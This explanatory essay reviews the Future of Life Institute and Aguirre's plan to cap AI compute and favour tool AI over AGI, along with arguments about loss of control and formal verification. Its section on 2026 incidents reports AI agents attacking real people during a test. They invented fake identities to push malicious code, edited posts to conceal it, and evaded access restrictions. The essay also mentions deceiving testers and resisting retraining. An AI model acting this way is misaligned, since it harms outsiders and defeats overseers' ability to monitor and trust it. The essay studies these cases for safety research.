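# The Future of Life Institute's plan to cap AI compute and build tool AI instead of AGI

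## What the plan is, who wrote it and the terms it uses

*Keep the Future Human* is a policy essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Aguirre wants governments to stop AI development short of machines that could replace people, and to turn the industry toward tools that people control. He published the essay on 5 March 2025, building on his earlier text *Close the Gates* (2024). His name for the whole package of measures, "gate closure", comes from that earlier title. The measures are meant to block two kinds of AI. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. The other is superintelligence, AI far beyond all human expertise combined.

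The plan consists of four legal measures and a preferred alternative to AGI. Developers would have to count and report the computation that goes into their larger AI systems. Governments would cap that computation at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for making a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one, and security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. Companies that build or operate AGI would face strict liability, which means they would pay for harm even if no one could prove them at fault. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A regulator would license AI in tiers, with stricter demands on more dangerous systems. The industry would build Tool AI instead of AGI. Tool AI either lacks at least one of the three AGI properties or comes with a guarantee that it stays under human control.

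The caps are meant to stop superintelligence, but Aguirre does not expect them to stop AGI. He writes that compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk, so only a very low cap would prevent an AGI strong enough to disrupt a society. He relies on liability and licensing for that instead. Countries could agree to raise the caps, or to lower them if better algorithms got more out of the same number of operations. Aguirre also leaves open that humanity may one day choose to build a controllable AGI, after a global discussion and with a much better scientific understanding of AI.

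### Training, inference, FLOP, agents and scaffolding

Current AI systems such as chatbots are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer has the network predict what comes next in examples and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, then follows with rounds of feedback from people and other AI systems. Inference is running the trained network to get an answer. For example, a phone keyboard that suggests the next word is trained before the phone goes on sale and performs inference whenever somebody types. For a leading model, training is a single enormous calculation that can last months, while inference is a much smaller one that the company repeats for every user.

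In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimal points. FLOP/s looks similar but measures speed, in operations per second.

Training GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the estimate Aguirre uses. A top consumer graphics card from that period performs 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so one card would need nearly two thousand years to do the same work. Aguirre estimates that a model of this kind must run at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text as fast as a human. He also notes that running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for thirty years adds up to roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's training total, though the resemblance to a human upbringing may be a coincidence. The plan limits total compute because it is a rough guide to how capable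 a system is, and limits speed because it affects whether the people overseeing the system can follow what it does.

An agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal with little human input. If asked to arrange a weekend away, it would compare trains, book a room and put the dates in a calendar, while a plain chatbot would offer advice and wait for a reply. Aguirre points out that even if each step succeeds 97% of the time, an agent will get a twenty-step task right only about half the time.

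Scaffolding is ordinary software around a model, and it is one way developers turn a chatbot into an agent. The software calls the model repeatedly, feeds earlier results back into it and connects it to tools such as a web search or a calculator. For example, a simple meal-planning program might ask a model for a week of dinners, look up the supermarket prices and send the total back with a request for something cheaper. Several models and programs linked in this way make a composite system. Aguirre favors composite systems because people can read the messages that pass between the parts. Much of his plan depends on whether a large enough assembly of tools is still a tool.

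### How the essay came about and whose views it states

Aguirre posted the first version in November 2023, eight months after FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024). Aguirre revised his text in February and September 2024, then rewrote it for March 2025.

Before the rewrite, the proposal rested almost entirely on compute limits. Aguirre wrote of "superhuman general-purpose AI" rather than AGI because he expected no sharp break between the general systems that already existed and better ones. He also wanted to stop close to those existing systems, at around 10²⁵ FLOP. He reasoned that nobody could tell at which step control would fail, and that a race gets harder to interrupt as it goes on. The 2025 training cap is a hundred times higher, but the rewrite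 also added the three-part definition of AGI, along with liability and licensing rules that build on it and apply well below the cap.

The revisions also reflect how fast AI was advancing. In one version, Aguirre wrote that no AI system could by itself carry out careful, reliable reasoning through many formal steps. He withdrew the claim in a footnote to the next version because OpenAI's o1-preview had just shown a strong ability to do this. An earlier table gives a 10% chance that scaling up existing techniques alone would bring AI reasoning to a high human level. In March 2025 he put the chance at 95% and regarded reasoning as "essentially solved". He labels these figures as his personal estimates. The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, now also carries a later essay by Aguirre, "Control Inversion", which argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it.

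Aguirre writes in the acknowledgments that the essay gives his own opinions, which are compatible with the official position of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) but do not state it. The essay is still closely connected to FLI. FLI's *Anthony Aguirre* page lists him as its president and CEO. It also notes that he holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and helped create the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose forecasts he quotes in an earlier version of the essay. OECD's *Anthony Aguirre* profile describes him as a co-founder of FLI. He thanks Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, among others, for comments, and FLI's *Our people* page lists both as board members. FLI also lists the earlier version of the essay among its own educational work.

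The Future of Life Institute's own position statement, from May 2024, supports a pause on frontier AI experiments, meaning new training runs for the most advanced models, and a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years. Aguirre sets no minimum term for his caps, which would stay until countries agreed to change them.

The second document, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), came out on 5 February 2025, a month before the essay, for the AI Action Summit in Paris. This short paper has the same compute caps as the essay and nearly the same risk tiers, but it leaves out the liability regime. It is also stricter about AGI. FLI would require a mathematical proof that such a system is controllable and will never resist being turned off, while Aguirre would accept a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of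 major harm stays below an authorized level. FLI also defines Tool AI differently, as any AI that people can control with a degree of assurance suited to its risk tier, regardless of which properties it lacks. These two papers set out what FLI has asked for as an organization, while the liability rules and the detailed case for gate closure are Aguirre's.

### What has changed since early 2025

The essay's examples quickly became dated. The strongest systems it discusses are OpenAI's o1 and o3, early models trained to reason at length before answering. Aguirre reports that o3 solved 25% of a set of problems meant to challenge elite mathematicians. He adds that most AI systems at the time could not carry out complex plans that require high accuracy.

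As of December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It has also solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. But AI still gets a good deal of paid work wrong. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025.

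Aguirre's usual example of a system that is general but not autonomous is GPT-4, which comes from an earlier period. When he wrote, AI companies were only beginning to shift their effort toward autonomous agents. Agents are now an ordinary commercial product, which matters because the plan depends on AI systems lacking at least one of the three properties.

### The rival positions and the points in dispute

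The closest alternatives to the plan are motivated by the same fears, but they would directly ban dangerous properties, such as the ability to self-replicate or escape confinement, however much compute a system used. Aguirre would forbid some of these properties too, and he says he would also endorse "A Narrow Path", which proposes outright prohibitions and a single international body through which all frontier development would pass. But he thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan.

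Others want AGI built, either quickly, for its benefits or to stay ahead of a rival country, or at a controlled pace that lets safety work keep up. Both groups think stopping short of AGI would be a serious mistake. Another group would regulate only what people do with AI, in medicine or hiring for instance, and would not limit how capable a model may become. Aguirre would probably answer them with his complaint about the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI by risk. He says the act can restrict the deployment of a dangerous system inside the EU but does not prevent anyone from developing AGI.

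Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, most of them at least partly open to evidence.

1. Do training and inference compute still limit what AI can do? If better algorithms can deliver the same capability for far less calculation, the caps lose their grip. Aguirre accepts that this may happen in time.
2. Can chips enforce the caps? The plan relies on hardware that reports its own use and refuses to run without permission, including in countries that would prefer to cheat.
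3. Do combined tools become autonomous general agents anyway? If ordinary scaffolding can supply the missing property, the boundary between Tool AI and AGI may not hold.
4. What would forgoing AGI cost in growth, jobs and wages? Aguirre concedes that cures for disease would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks that Tool AI can deliver almost everything people want.
5. Does racing to AGI weaken the countries that race? Aguirre holds that AGI would take power away from whoever built it. If he is right, the United States and China each have a selfish reason to stop, and if he is wrong, an agreement between them becomes much harder to reach.

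## The case for not building AGI

Most people who want to stop short of AGI don't object to AI in general, and their objection to AGI is conditional. Aguirre thinks a controllable AGI may be possible one day, but that building it cannot go well while private companies race each other with little oversight and the great powers distrust one another. On the present course, he expects AGI to disrupt societies badly, make a major war more likely, escape human control and lead to a superintelligence that nobody could steer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, is blunter in an endorsement on the essay's website, Keep the Future Human. He writes that creating AGI is suicidal and that people are doing it for benefits they could get without it.

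### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

"Human-level AI" is a poor target for a law because people's abilities differ enormously, and AI is already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Aguirre thinks his three properties give a more useful definition. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's input or oversight. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle, including new ones. Intelligence is competence at those tasks. What he calls full AGI works at or above the level of top experts on essentially every intellectual task, a standard no single person meets. His examples include a full AGI that reads every new medical paper, designs treatment plans, manages clinical trials and schedules staff at a research hospital, and one that does equivalent work for an organized crime syndicate.

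He places the worst risk where the three properties overlap because people keep some control over a system that lacks one of them. A self-driving car acts on its own, but it only drives. A chess program may find moves that no human could predict, but all of them are chess moves. A chatbot that can only give information leaves the action to its user, and a personal assistant of modest ability makes mistakes that people can catch. When a system has all three properties, nobody can predict what kinds of things it will do, it can act without approval, and it may outthink anyone who tries to intervene. Such a system could also fully replace a worker, which is why companies want one.

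These are matters of degree. Aguirre ranks systems just below full AGI if they do most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy". He thought OpenAI's o3, given tools, might already qualify in mathematics and programming. The agents of late 2026 have moved further in the same direction, so their conduct is relevant to his argument, although none of them is the AGI he wants to prevent.

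### How people would lose control

Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what people want. Aguirre divides this into three parts: working out what people want, getting the system to act on it consistently, and making the system care about those wants instead of acting as if it did. In his sense, a system cares if people have strong enough grounds for relying on it to stake their lives on it, whether or not it has feelings. Developers train systems by rewarding behavior they like, which works up to a point. But a system can learn what people approve of and use that knowledge without sharing their aims, and its behavior may look the same as if it did share them. Aguirre compares such a system to a high-functioning psychopath, someone who knows the rules and follows them when doing so benefits them.

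The psychopath analogy rests on the claim that nobody has a method, even in theory, for making an AI system value what people value. If that is right, developers cannot guarantee that a system will have those values. The claim does not establish how often training will fail, and a system might turn out to be trustworthy even if nobody can prove it.

An AI that always obeyed would not need to care about people, but companies do not aim for complete obedience. They train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help mixing a poison. Aguirre approves of this refusal but counts it as a small, harmless case of a machine not doing what its user asked. A much more capable system that overrode people for what it took to be their own good would be out of control in the same sense.

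An AI system can become dangerous without having a hostile goal. If someone tells a capable agent to make money or reduce pollution, it has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, which researchers call instrumental goals because they help with almost any task. Aguirre compares this to corporations, which set out to make a profit and end up seeking political power or undermining research that shows their products do harm. The argument does not depend on this analogy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that this behavior differs from an ordinary malfunction because a broken machine can do a lot of damage but does not work against the people trying to contain it.

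How strongly real systems will pursue such goals is an empirical question. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sets out the case as three premises. The first is that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents. The second is that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which companies may deploy anyway under competitive pressure. The third is that some of those imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans. The paper calls these premises "plausible but not certain". Aguirre is more confident and treats power-seeking as a nearly unavoidable result of making agents more capable.

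Aguirre thinks that even if developers solved all of this and AGI did exactly what its owner asked, competition would push people to give up control. He imagines a chief executive whose rivals use AGI to make faster and better decisions. The executive gets an AGI too, and its advice is consistently good. Overruling it increasingly hurts the company, and in the end the executive only clicks "yes". A military commander facing an AI-assisted enemy would be in the same position. He adds that rival governments might go to war to stop each other from getting that far. The argument rests on incentives and assumes that no one can limit all the competitors at once. Aguirre's own plan is an attempt to impose such limits, so he is describing what would happen without them, not an inevitable outcome.

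He then argues that AGI would not stay at the human level for long. By his definition, it would be at least as good as the best AI researchers, so it could design its own successors, and developers under competitive pressure would let it. Some of his allies would ban self-improvement outright for this reason. Aguirre says the progression "is not a law of nature" and would be easier to stop if only a few parties held AGI and none of them felt forced to race. His definition implies that AGI could begin improving itself, but any claim about how far and how fast the process would go is a forecast.

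Aguirre argues that nobody could control the result. He asks readers to imagine the boss of a large company whose employees all work a hundred times as fast as the boss does. In one eight-hour day, each employee would do 800 hours of work, or twenty 40-hour weeks. He also cites the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. In Aguirre's rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary.

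More exactly, Ashby's law concerns a regulator that answers each of *D* possible disturbances with one of *R* possible responses. If the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. With twelve disturbances and three responses, for example, at least four outcomes remain possible.

Ashby's law is sound mathematics, but it proves less about AI than Aguirre suggests. It shows that a person could not manage everything a superintelligence does, though cruder control might still be possible. Someone who only cares whether a machine is on or off needs a single switch. The switch fails if the machine has both a reason to disable it and the ability to do so, so Aguirre still needs the argument about instrumental goals as well as Ashby's law. He says that the impossibility of control "approaches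 a mathematical fact", but concedes in a note that the formal results have had less scrutiny than results in pure mathematics. He also hopes that a general intelligence built by completely different methods might have provable safety properties.

His best-known comparison is between a person controlling a superintelligence and a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the two are so different in speed and range of action that the word "control" would mean nothing. He uses the fern again to argue against having each generation of AI align the next. In this version, the fern charms a first grader, who writes instructions for a second grader, and so on up to the chief executive. General Motors ends up serving the fern only as far as its leaders happen to care about ferns. The comparison makes the problem easy to picture, but it assumes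 that the gap between people and a superintelligence would be that wide. It also leaves out the advantage people would have from designing at least the first versions of AGI.

### What AI agents did in 2026

When Aguirre wrote the essay, his evidence of misbehavior came from evaluations in which models deceived their testers or tried to avoid being retrained. In July 2026 an agent targeted real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. AISI had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and deliberately left internet access on. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of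 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or to leave outsiders alone. A faulty prompt made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

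Mythos 5 had described its targets as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the attack. The AISI researchers recreated the moment before the attack in a simulator with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, the model would usually say, when asked separately, that attacking was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

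Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of the six, the evidence became unclear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

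These results fit Aguirre's claim about training quite well, since the model could give the right answer and then act against it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a less sweeping explanation, that safety training may carry over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks, which better training might fix. The evidence on instrumental goals is weaker. The agents collected accounts and false identities, but AISI attributes this to their efforts to finish the task, and none tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The incident provides no evidence about competitive delegation or superintelligence.

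Other cases were milder and came from more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these actions much less serious than the hacking incidents.

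A skeptic can reply that people found these failures, studied them and began to fix them. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its security alert and is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic had four earlier incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious. It adds that Claude kept to its assigned exercise in those four incidents, never tried to hide evidence, and is unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. In a different kind of test, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four leading models in the role of coding assistants at an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging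 safety research. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on older tests in which models had resorted to blackmail.

But the detection was partly luck. The agents in AISI's test had been misbehaving since July 25, three days before general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the company's four incidents. The edited posts in the AISI case also look a lot like concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in documents published with its models, so studying them had not been enough to remove them. Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may accept the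 model's excuse.

Newer Claude models did better. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5 in their replay of the incident. However, that model's reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that reason this way generally do not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. By contrast, a September entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* says that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Aguirre predicted that such problems would only grow as AI became more powerful. The record so far is mixed, but it supports his more basic claim that developers cannot yet guarantee how their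 agents will behave.

### Who holds the view now

The best-known public version of the position is narrower than the essay's. In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably. The statement does not call for compute caps, liability rules or a ban on AGI. However, it describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is not far above what Aguirre calls full AGI. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

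FLI released a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. It found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever, while 5% favored fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would accept a system proven safe and controllable and people who would never accept one, so it is better evidence of support for a conditional ban than for a permanent one. The poll also comes from an organization that campaigns for such a ban.

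The campaign has since taken on a broader "pro-human" label. The page for the Future of Life Institute's December 2026 podcast episode with Aguirre, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, lists the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Pro-Human Assembly 2026 among the institute's recent projects. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends the essay as a way to drive innovation and scientific progress without threatening national security or public safety.

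## Tool AI and the demand for guaranteed control

Aguirre's alternative to AGI would leave most of the AI industry in business. Companies would still build AI for science, medicine, education and office work, but people would stay in charge of it. "Engineering the future", the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on this alternative, compares tools that still carry risks to a chainsaw, which can badly injure someone but does not go anywhere by itself, rather than to a pet tiger.

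### Two definitions of Tool AI

The essay counts a system as a tool if it lacks one of the three AGI properties or comes with guaranteed human control. The Future of Life Institute considers only control. The assurance of control it demands depends on a system's risk tier, which is the number of the three properties the system has to a high degree. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, scores one, for intelligence. GPT-3, an early language model, also scores one, for generality, because it could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. OpenAI's o3 scores two.

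A bot that trades shares on its own is a tool under the essay's definition because it can do nothing else, but under FLI's it becomes a tool only when it passes a safety audit. The difference is small in practice, since Aguirre also wants developers to make tools controllable in proportion to their capability.

FLI placed o3 in the second tier because it was general and intelligent but not very autonomous. FLI considers a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. The leading agents of late 2026 do this routinely, so they would probably fall into the third tier, which FLI equates with AGI. Their makers would then have to prove them controllable or remove much of their autonomy before selling them.

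### The kinds of system the plan allows

Narrow systems can be far better than people at one task and still be easy to control. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, and a biologist decides what to do with the prediction. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. But narrow systems often fail in unusual situations. A self-driving car, for example, needs broad knowledge of the world to drive reliably, even though driving looks like a narrow task. Aguirre suggests a compromise in which developers spend half of a computing budget on general training and half on a few specialties. The resulting system might be superhuman at those specialties and close to human level at everything else.

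A passive question-answerer, or "oracle", can be general and very intelligent because it leaves all action to the user. But it is difficult to keep passive, since ordinary scaffolding can turn its answers into actions. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training such systems to have a limited ability to plan, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make them less useful, because people often want that advice.

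The plan also allows general systems that work at a human level but no higher. An office assistant of this kind could write letters and analyze accounts, and an expert could still find its mistakes.

Composites would do the most demanding work. In a hospital, one model might read scans, another might search medical research, and an ordinary program might check doses, while a doctor reads the messages they exchange. No single part would be close to AGI. Aguirre takes this idea from earlier designs, including Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services". He accepts that AI systems could exchange information more efficiently in a form that people cannot read, but he would give up that efficiency. He also expects compute caps to make composites more attractive to developers, because the caps would limit the training of a single enormous network. Critics doubt that a composite would remain a tool.

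### A number and a reason to believe it

Aguirre's version of meaningful human control requires people to be closely involved in what a system does and to make the important decisions themselves. It also requires the system's makers to guarantee limits on what it can do when it acts on its own. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability that something will happen, such as a failure, together with a reason to believe that probability.

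Other industries already work this way. FLI's example is nuclear power in the United States, where government-appointed experts must approve a company's study that puts the risk of a meltdown below one in a million per year. The reasoning behind such an estimate often matters more than the number. Suppose a car has two sensors and each misses a pedestrian one time in a thousand. Both will miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million if their failures are independent, but fog that blinds both at once could make the true rate much higher.

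Companies can also estimate a failure rate from testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. The result also depends on traffic staying the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

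Testing is even less reliable for AI that can recognize a test and behave differently during it. Testers also miss flaws when AI doesn't do this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### Proving that an off switch works

Formal verification replaces test runs with a mathematical proof that covers every possible run. It requires an exact statement of what must be true, a model of the system's surroundings, and a way to prove the statement within that model.

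A short program could sit between an AI system and a robot arm. In each cycle, it first checks the off switch. If someone has pressed the switch, the program stops permanently. Otherwise, it requests one movement from the AI and sends it to the arm. Verifying the off switch would take four steps.

1. An engineer writes the specification: after anyone presses the switch, the program sends the arm at most one more movement.
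2. The engineer writes the world model, which lists the assumptions. The switch stays down and reports its position correctly, and the arm takes commands only from this program.
3. A person or an AI finds a proof. If someone presses the switch just after the program has looked at it, one more movement can go through. The next cycle begins with another look, so the program stops there and sends nothing afterward. This is true whatever the AI asks for, so nobody has to understand the neural network.
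4. A separate program, the checker, confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the software that checks the proof. Checking a proof is quick, even when finding it takes an enormous search. They mention a checker for general mathematics that is only 300 lines of code, short enough for a person to read and understand. They would also build chips that run only programs with a valid proof. One of their proposed AI kill switches, a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving new digital permits, builds on a suggestion by Aguirre.

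The off-switch proof is easy because it concerns a few lines of ordinary code. FLI wants a proof that an AGI will never resist being turned off, which would be far harder. An AGI could leave the switch alone and persuade its owner not to press it, or copy itself to another computer beforehand, and the proof about the robot arm would still be correct. To rule out these moves, the specification would have to define persuasion and copying, and the world model would have to include the owner and the internet.

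Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid proving things about large neural networks, which the leading AI systems of 2026 still use. AI would discover useful methods, and AI tools would then translate them into conventional code that is easier to verify. They argue that the translated code need not perform worse, since neural networks owe their power to how well they learn. But they admit that an AI may have to become AGI before it can translate all of its own knowledge, so they also propose having a second AI examine the first.

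### Why harm is hard to specify

A proof covers only what people have specified, and most harms people fear from AI have no exact definition. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. They could also pick something easier to measure, such as hospital visits, but a system optimized to reduce that number might discourage sick people from going. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

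Biology raises the same problem. A DNA-making machine that provably refuses every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens is a realistic goal. Dalrymple and colleagues also imagine an AI that could verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker broadly favors using AI to write verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety and thinks it could not compete with generally capable AI.

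The world model may also be wrong. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for *n* steps, and the model has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the chance that the specification holds in reality should then be at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90% over 100 steps but less than 50% over 700. They would therefore let a system run only for a limited time before someone verifies it again, and shut it down safely if events contradict the model.

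Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles to guaranteed control are theoretical as well as practical. According to Young, even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This matters less than it may seem to, because engineers routinely solve large problems of this class when they check chip designs, and they can choose designs that are easy to verify.

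In reply to the broader objection, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that other people can challenge them. This is a good reason to state assumptions openly, but it does not make them true. They also argue that if an AI can carry out elaborate harmful plans, then accurate models of the world must be possible, but people also need to be able to read the model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both accurate and understandable, and add that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing a wide range of things that people might do and proving the system safe against all of them. That avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but perhaps few useful systems would pass.

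Tegmark and Omohundro's more modest answer is to start with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Proofs of such properties would make a powerful AI harder to steal or misuse, even if no one ever manages to define harm.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. The best theorem-proving AI they cited could prove 82.6% of the theorems in one mathematical library, all of which people had already proved.

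AI has since become much better at finding proofs. OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, 2026. By the next day it had also been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI released both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that Lean had checked those proofs too.

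These results weaken the old complaint that formal proofs take too much skilled labor. Human experts put enormous effort into building seL4, the core of an operating system, and proving its properties. AI that can settle a famous conjecture should have little trouble verifying the program that guards the robot arm, although large programs have far more cases to cover.

The rest of the problem has changed much less. A mathematical conjecture usually has a precise statement that experts agree on, while a rule against manipulating people does not. AI can help draft and criticize specifications, as Dalrymple and colleagues expected, but people still have to judge whether a draft describes what they want. A proof about a design also can't establish that the physical machine matches it.

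Cryptography also shows how a correct proof can lose some of its value. A security proof typically shows that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem. The main result in the Claude papers is a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. It does not break the current US standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). But any security proof that relies on the difficulty of those problems now offers less assurance, even though every step is still valid.

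### Bengio's Scientist AI

Another way to keep control of a very intelligent system is to build one that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called Scientist AI. It would form theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Scientists could use it to design experiments, and AI researchers could use it to develop smarter systems more safely. It could also estimate the probability that an agent's next action will do harm and block the action if the risk is too high. In the essay's terms, Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but not autonomous.

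Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail* reports nearly $30 million in donations and names FLI among the donors.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It starts from the problem that AI trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Under their proposal, the training data would record who said what. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, the data would record that the engineer wrote it, and the AI would have to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe. The AI would also treat the engineer's wishes and fears as things to explain instead of copy.

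Training would also reward the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, not for what happens when people use its predictions. The predictor might forecast that a warning about a bank would cause customers to withdraw their money, but training would give it no reason to prefer or avoid that outcome.

Bengio and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would carry too high a risk of serious harm even behind a guardrail. In simplified notation, the limit is *C* × *R*. If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their training score, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

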